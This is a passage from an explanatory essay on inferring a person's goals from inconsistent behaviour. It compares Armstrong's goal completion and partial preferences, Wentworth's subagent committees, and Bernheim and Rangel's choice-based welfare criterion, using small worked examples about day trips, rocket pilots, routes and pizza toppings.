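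| Rewards | Gallery | Cinema | Swim | Cliff walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Coast multiplied by 10 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Coast plus 5 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

Her brother now wants to give her a day out. Under the original rewards, he should send her to the city, where her best afternoon is worth 3 rather than 2. Under either of the other rows, he should send her to the coast. He cannot tell which row is right from anything she has done on her working Saturdays.

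An observer can multiply the rewards in one region by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing the agent's behaviour there, provided they adjust the exit values to match. Each region therefore has its own unit and zero. With $k$ regions, an observer who fixes the unit and zero of one region still lacks those of the others, which are $2(k-1)$ numbers, or 18 for ten regions.

Soft optimality seems to supply the units, because a soft-optimal agent chooses more consistently when more is at stake. For a choice that affects nothing later, the difference between two rewards is

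$$r(a)-r(b)=\sigma\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}$$

A man drinks tea instead of coffee on 99 mornings out of 100. He also has two job offers, and whenever he thinks about them he has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the first. If $\sigma$ is 1 in both cases, tea is worth ln 99 = 4.6 more to him than coffee, while the first job is worth only ln 1.5 = 0.41 more than the second. His choice of drink then appears to matter eleven times as much as his choice of job.

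That could be true if the jobs are about equally good for him. But one job may be far better, and he may be wavering because they are hard to compare. If his noise level is 50 times as high for jobs as for drinks, the difference between the jobs is 20, and the choice of job matters over four times as much as the choice of drink. An observer who assumes the same noise level everywhere is using how consistently he chooses to measure how much he cares. Even if the assumption is correct, it fixes only the units of the local rewards, and their zero points are still unknown.

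The brother could watch where his sister goes when nobody sends her anywhere, or he could ask her. If she says that a swim would be just as good as the gallery, and a cliff walk just as good as the cinema, he can add 1 to the original coast rewards and compare the two places. Each further region needs only two such answers. However, her answers may depend on where she is when he asks. If they differ between the sea and her desk, the comparison between regions is itself local.

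### Completing a goal from fragments

In Armstrong's "goal completion", a person supplies some of the missing numbers directly by stating part of the goal, and the machine infers the rest from human behaviour. A second post, also called *Goal completion*, works through an example in which a rocket starts 36 squares from a space station and has to stop there. Each turn carries a penalty of 1. The pilot can change the rocket's speed by up to 3 per turn. A change of 2 makes passengers uncomfortable and carries a penalty of 10, while a change of 3 kills some of them and carries a penalty of 1,000. The human pilots therefore never change speed by more than 1 and take 12 turns to arrive.

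The machine knows the penalty for each turn and has to infer the other two penalties. If we ignore discounting, a pilot could arrive in nine turns with two changes of 3, one at the start and one at the end. The human pilots took three turns longer to avoid those changes, so the penalty for each change of 3 must be at least 1.5. No other route gives a higher minimum, so a penalty of 2 explains their flying as well as a penalty of 1,000 does. Suppose the machine settles on 2 and later has to deliver urgent medicine, when the penalty for each turn of delay is 10. It will kill passengers with six changes of 3 to arrive five turns earlier than the human pilots did, because it expects to avoid 50 in delay penalties and incur only 12 for the changes.

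The post acknowledges that the machine can't learn how the two penalties compare from pilots who never incur either, but suggests other sources for this information. Actuaries may have worked out how injury compares with death, and the stated goal can include their figure. Pilots can demonstrate emergency flights, in which they might accept discomfort but not deaths. The machine can also ask people to check its guesses, especially when very different penalties fit the data equally well. This is a reasonable reply for a rocket with two penalties, but in ordinary life the observer has to know which trade-offs will matter before anyone can supply them.

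Armstrong later proposed building a utility function from partial preferences. A partial preference is a simple judgement that one situation is better than another, together with the mental model in which the person makes that judgement. For example, someone might think "I'd rather be rich than poor" while holding everything else constant. Because these preferences are part of a person's thinking and not just their behaviour, Armstrong can avoid the result he proved with Mindermann, that behaviour fits any reward under some planner. He still has to assume that we should count such judgements as preferences.

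In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies the idea to a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. Short hypothetical questions reveal the robot's partial preferences, each weighted by how strongly the robot holds it, and a formula combines them into one utility function. The robot dislikes seeing a blue egg move along the conveyor belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. Because these two categories can't be compared, the procedure gives them the same average value. As a result, an egg near the start of the belt has a positive value, although the robot has never shown any liking for eggs on the belt. Armstrong calls these values very odd.

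Under the same rule, an option the woman would never choose could determine where her brother sends her. With the original rewards, the city options average 2.5 and the coast options 1.5. Once he makes the averages equal, the gallery and the swim are each 0.5 above average, so the two places tie. If he then adds an afternoon in a city traffic jam, worth −5, the city average falls to 0 and the gallery is 3 above average, so he sends her to the city.

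Armstrong's remedy is to include the agent's preferences about its own preferences. The robot thinks that only preferences involving the bins should matter, and this view has enough weight to remove the odd values. A person could likewise say that traffic jams shouldn't affect the comparison. *Some Comments* objects that people often describe how to combine their preferences in ways that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. A reader commenting on that post suggests that the machine should work out every reasonable way to generalise from a person's judgements, find cases where the generalisations disagree, and ask about those cases. The author replies that people are unreliable about unfamiliar cases too. The suggestion would still help the brother, whose sister knows both places well, but would help less with choices nobody has faced before.

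The meaning of a local reward is also unclear in unfamiliar cases. When purple cubes arrive, the robot could ignore them, treat them as partly red, or put them in a bin between the other two. All three policies agree with its earlier preferences. An observer who applies a local reward outside its region must likewise choose among different ways to extend it. Armstrong has since worked on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation", which AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes as extending a concept sensibly to different situations.

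*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the deeper objection that some human values may be incommensurable. If friendship and scientific discovery have no common unit, a utility function that assigns them one misdescribes the person, however carefully it is built. Armstrong can reply that he is constructing a utility function, not discovering one, and that a machine acting for a person will make some trade-offs anyway, which an explicit function lets people inspect. But he would then be conceding that the finished function contains decisions that weren't in the person's preferences.

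### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes agents without assuming any exchange rate between their values. In one example, a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. No utility function over cities fits these preferences. Wentworth therefore splits each city into several states, according to how the traveller got there. The traveller can't move directly between "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia", and has no preference between them.

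Wentworth represents such gaps with a committee. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee makes a change only if it leaves no member worse off. If one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and another wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. Wentworth argues that a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. When there are finitely many possibilities, a finite committee is enough, and the smallest number of members that works is called the order dimension of the preferences.

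If we make each local reward a voting member, the scaling problem disappears, because multiplying one member's rewards by 10 doesn't change how it votes. For example, a woman might have one reward for getting home quickly and another for quiet.

| Route | Quick | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Street | 5 | 2 |
| New footpath | 6 | 3 |
| Park | 3 | 6 |

If she usually takes the street, a helper can safely suggest the footpath, which is better on both counts. Neither committee member needs to know how much the other cares. But one of them will veto any move between the footpath and the park, so the helper's advice depends on where she started, and the committee will keep her in the park even if she ended up there by accident.

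A set of local rewards also doesn't necessarily behave like a committee whose members can each veto a move. In a switching model, only one reward is active at a time, and the others have no effect on the agent's choice. The agent that circles three rooms forever follows a local reward at every step, but a committee with fixed utilities wouldn't approve the whole cycle, because the moves can't all be improvements if they lead back to the same room. We could include the number of completed laps in the state so that no state recurs, but then any behaviour would count as consistent and the test couldn't rule anything out.

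Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author argue that the members would do better to sign a contract giving up some of their vetoes. In their example, David and John share a pizza and can swap it when both agree.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can make a contract in which John agrees to the first swap in return for David's agreement to the second. If they make both swaps, they go from mushroom to pepperoni and each gains 1. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can randomize whether each promise applies, so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The contract gives them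 a single ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. According to this argument, a committee therefore has an incentive to turn itself into an agent with one utility function.

The post lists several gaps in its argument. For instance, the members must expect the same offers, and they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The argument doesn't fit local rewards in a switching model well, because the agent doesn't foresee its own switches and so has no reason to make concessions to a goal it doesn't expect to have. The committee can therefore still describe how such an agent behaves, even if a more far-sighted agent would abandon it.

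Another problem for a helper is that many contracts may benefit every member, with some favouring quick routes and others quiet ones. The post treats the choice between them as a bargaining problem. A helper who chooses a contract for the woman also sets her exchange rate between speed and quiet, as Armstrong's procedure does.

### Keeping only uncontradicted choices

Economists meet the same difficulty when they ask whether a policy benefits someone whose choices are inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, set aside what people really want and judge welfare by their choices alone. They separate the options from ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner doesn't count as part of the outcome, such as the order of a list or the time of the decision. One option is unambiguously chosen over another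 if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation never runs in a circle, even if the person's choices do, as long as every finite set of options comes up in some situation. They also prove that it ranks as many pairs of options as any rule can without overruling a choice. To apply it to local rewards, we can treat whatever determines the active reward as the ancillary condition $d$ and write $u_d$ for the utility function that the person follows under it. If every set of options can come up under every condition, $x$ is unambiguously chosen over $y$ exactly when

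$$u_d(x)>u_d(y)\quad\text{for every } d$$

Take a man who plans his evening in the morning and often changes his mind at night.

| Plan | Value in the morning | Value at night |
|---|---|---|
| Film at nine | 2 | 5 |
| Film at ten | 1 | 4 |
| Early night | 6 | 3 |

At both times he would choose the film at nine over the film at ten, so a helper can move a ten o'clock film to nine. His choices conflict over whether to watch a film at all, so the method doesn't rank those two options. As with the committee, multiplying one column by 10 doesn't change these results. The method gives no priority to the option he already has, though, so it gives a helper who finds him watching a film no reason to leave it on or to turn it off.

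It does require him to face all the options under both conditions, which local data often don't provide. The woman who works Saturdays never has a gallery and a beach available on the same afternoon. Her brother therefore can't tell from her local rewards whether one is unambiguously better, and he needs the same missing comparisons as before.

A more general objection is that few comparisons may remain once the conflicting ones are removed. If a person had ten unrelated local rewards, all ten would rank a given pair of options the same way in only one case in 512. Bernheim and Rangel expect much more agreement, because theories of human error usually assume choices are mostly coherent. They also prove that their criterion approaches the ordinary one as the anomalies become small. The method should therefore work well for a person with a few local quirks, but badly for one whose behaviour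 is strongly inconsistent with optimality, which is the case in the founding question.

To reduce the ambiguity, the planner can discard choices people make when confused or manipulated. Suppose a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Both the jam and buying nothing are defensible if the planner counts all of these choices, but only the jam is defensible if the planner decides that thirty flavours overwhelmed the shopper and discards that choice.

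The result may then depend entirely on which choices the planner decides to discard. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who prefers one option a day ahead and another when the moment comes. Some people trust the earlier choice because temptation can't distort it, while others trust the later one because the person fully appreciates the reward only at that point. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy." They reply that anyone who discards a choice should have to justify it openly, and that their framework shows exactly where two analysts disagree. In a later paper, Bernheim adds that the main alternatives, which infer or measure a person's well-being, also face serious conceptual difficulties.

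### Who decides what counts as a mistake

One test Bernheim and Rangel offer for whether a feature of a situation belongs to the outcome is to ask what would change if someone else made the choice. A red car is still red if a planner picks it, so its colour is part of the outcome. The moment when a person decides belongs to the act of choosing, and loses its meaning if somebody else decides. They treat hunger as part of the outcome, because it affects what food is worth to the person.

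This removes some apparent conflicts between local rewards. A mouse that goes to the water when thirsty and home after drinking has one preference for when it is thirsty and another for when it has had enough. These preferences are compatible, so a helper can respect both.

The test is harder to apply to someone who gives in to a doughnut when she smells it, because she might behave the same way in two different cases. If the smell makes the doughnut taste better, the smell is part of what she gets. If it only makes the shop harder to walk past, the smell is a condition of choice, and her decision at the door conflicts with the one she made at home.

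People sometimes try to control their own later choices, but this may not show what they really want. The man with the film could set a timer in the morning to turn off the television at nine, and at night be just as willing to pay to cancel it. An observer who counts the timer as his real wish and the cancellation as a lapse is assuming that plans should count for more than decisions in the moment. That seems right for many smokers but wrong for a man who plans every morning to work until midnight and goes out with his friends every evening instead.

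Observing more behaviour can show how often each choice occurs, what triggers it and how much the person would pay to prevent it. These facts should influence a helper's judgement, but they don't determine how much each should count. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a utility function fitted to choices only restates them, so it can't resolve the conflicts between them. The same applies to local rewards, which restate the choices region by region. Calling one local reward a goal and another an error adds a judgement that we have to defend on other grounds.

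A helper can often avoid this judgement. The brother can look for a day out that suits both of his sister's local rewards, or ask her the same questions in both places and see whether her answers agree. If they don't, he can give her a ticket valid for either journey. A doctor with an unconscious patient can't avoid the judgement, and must decide which of the patient's earlier choices to follow.
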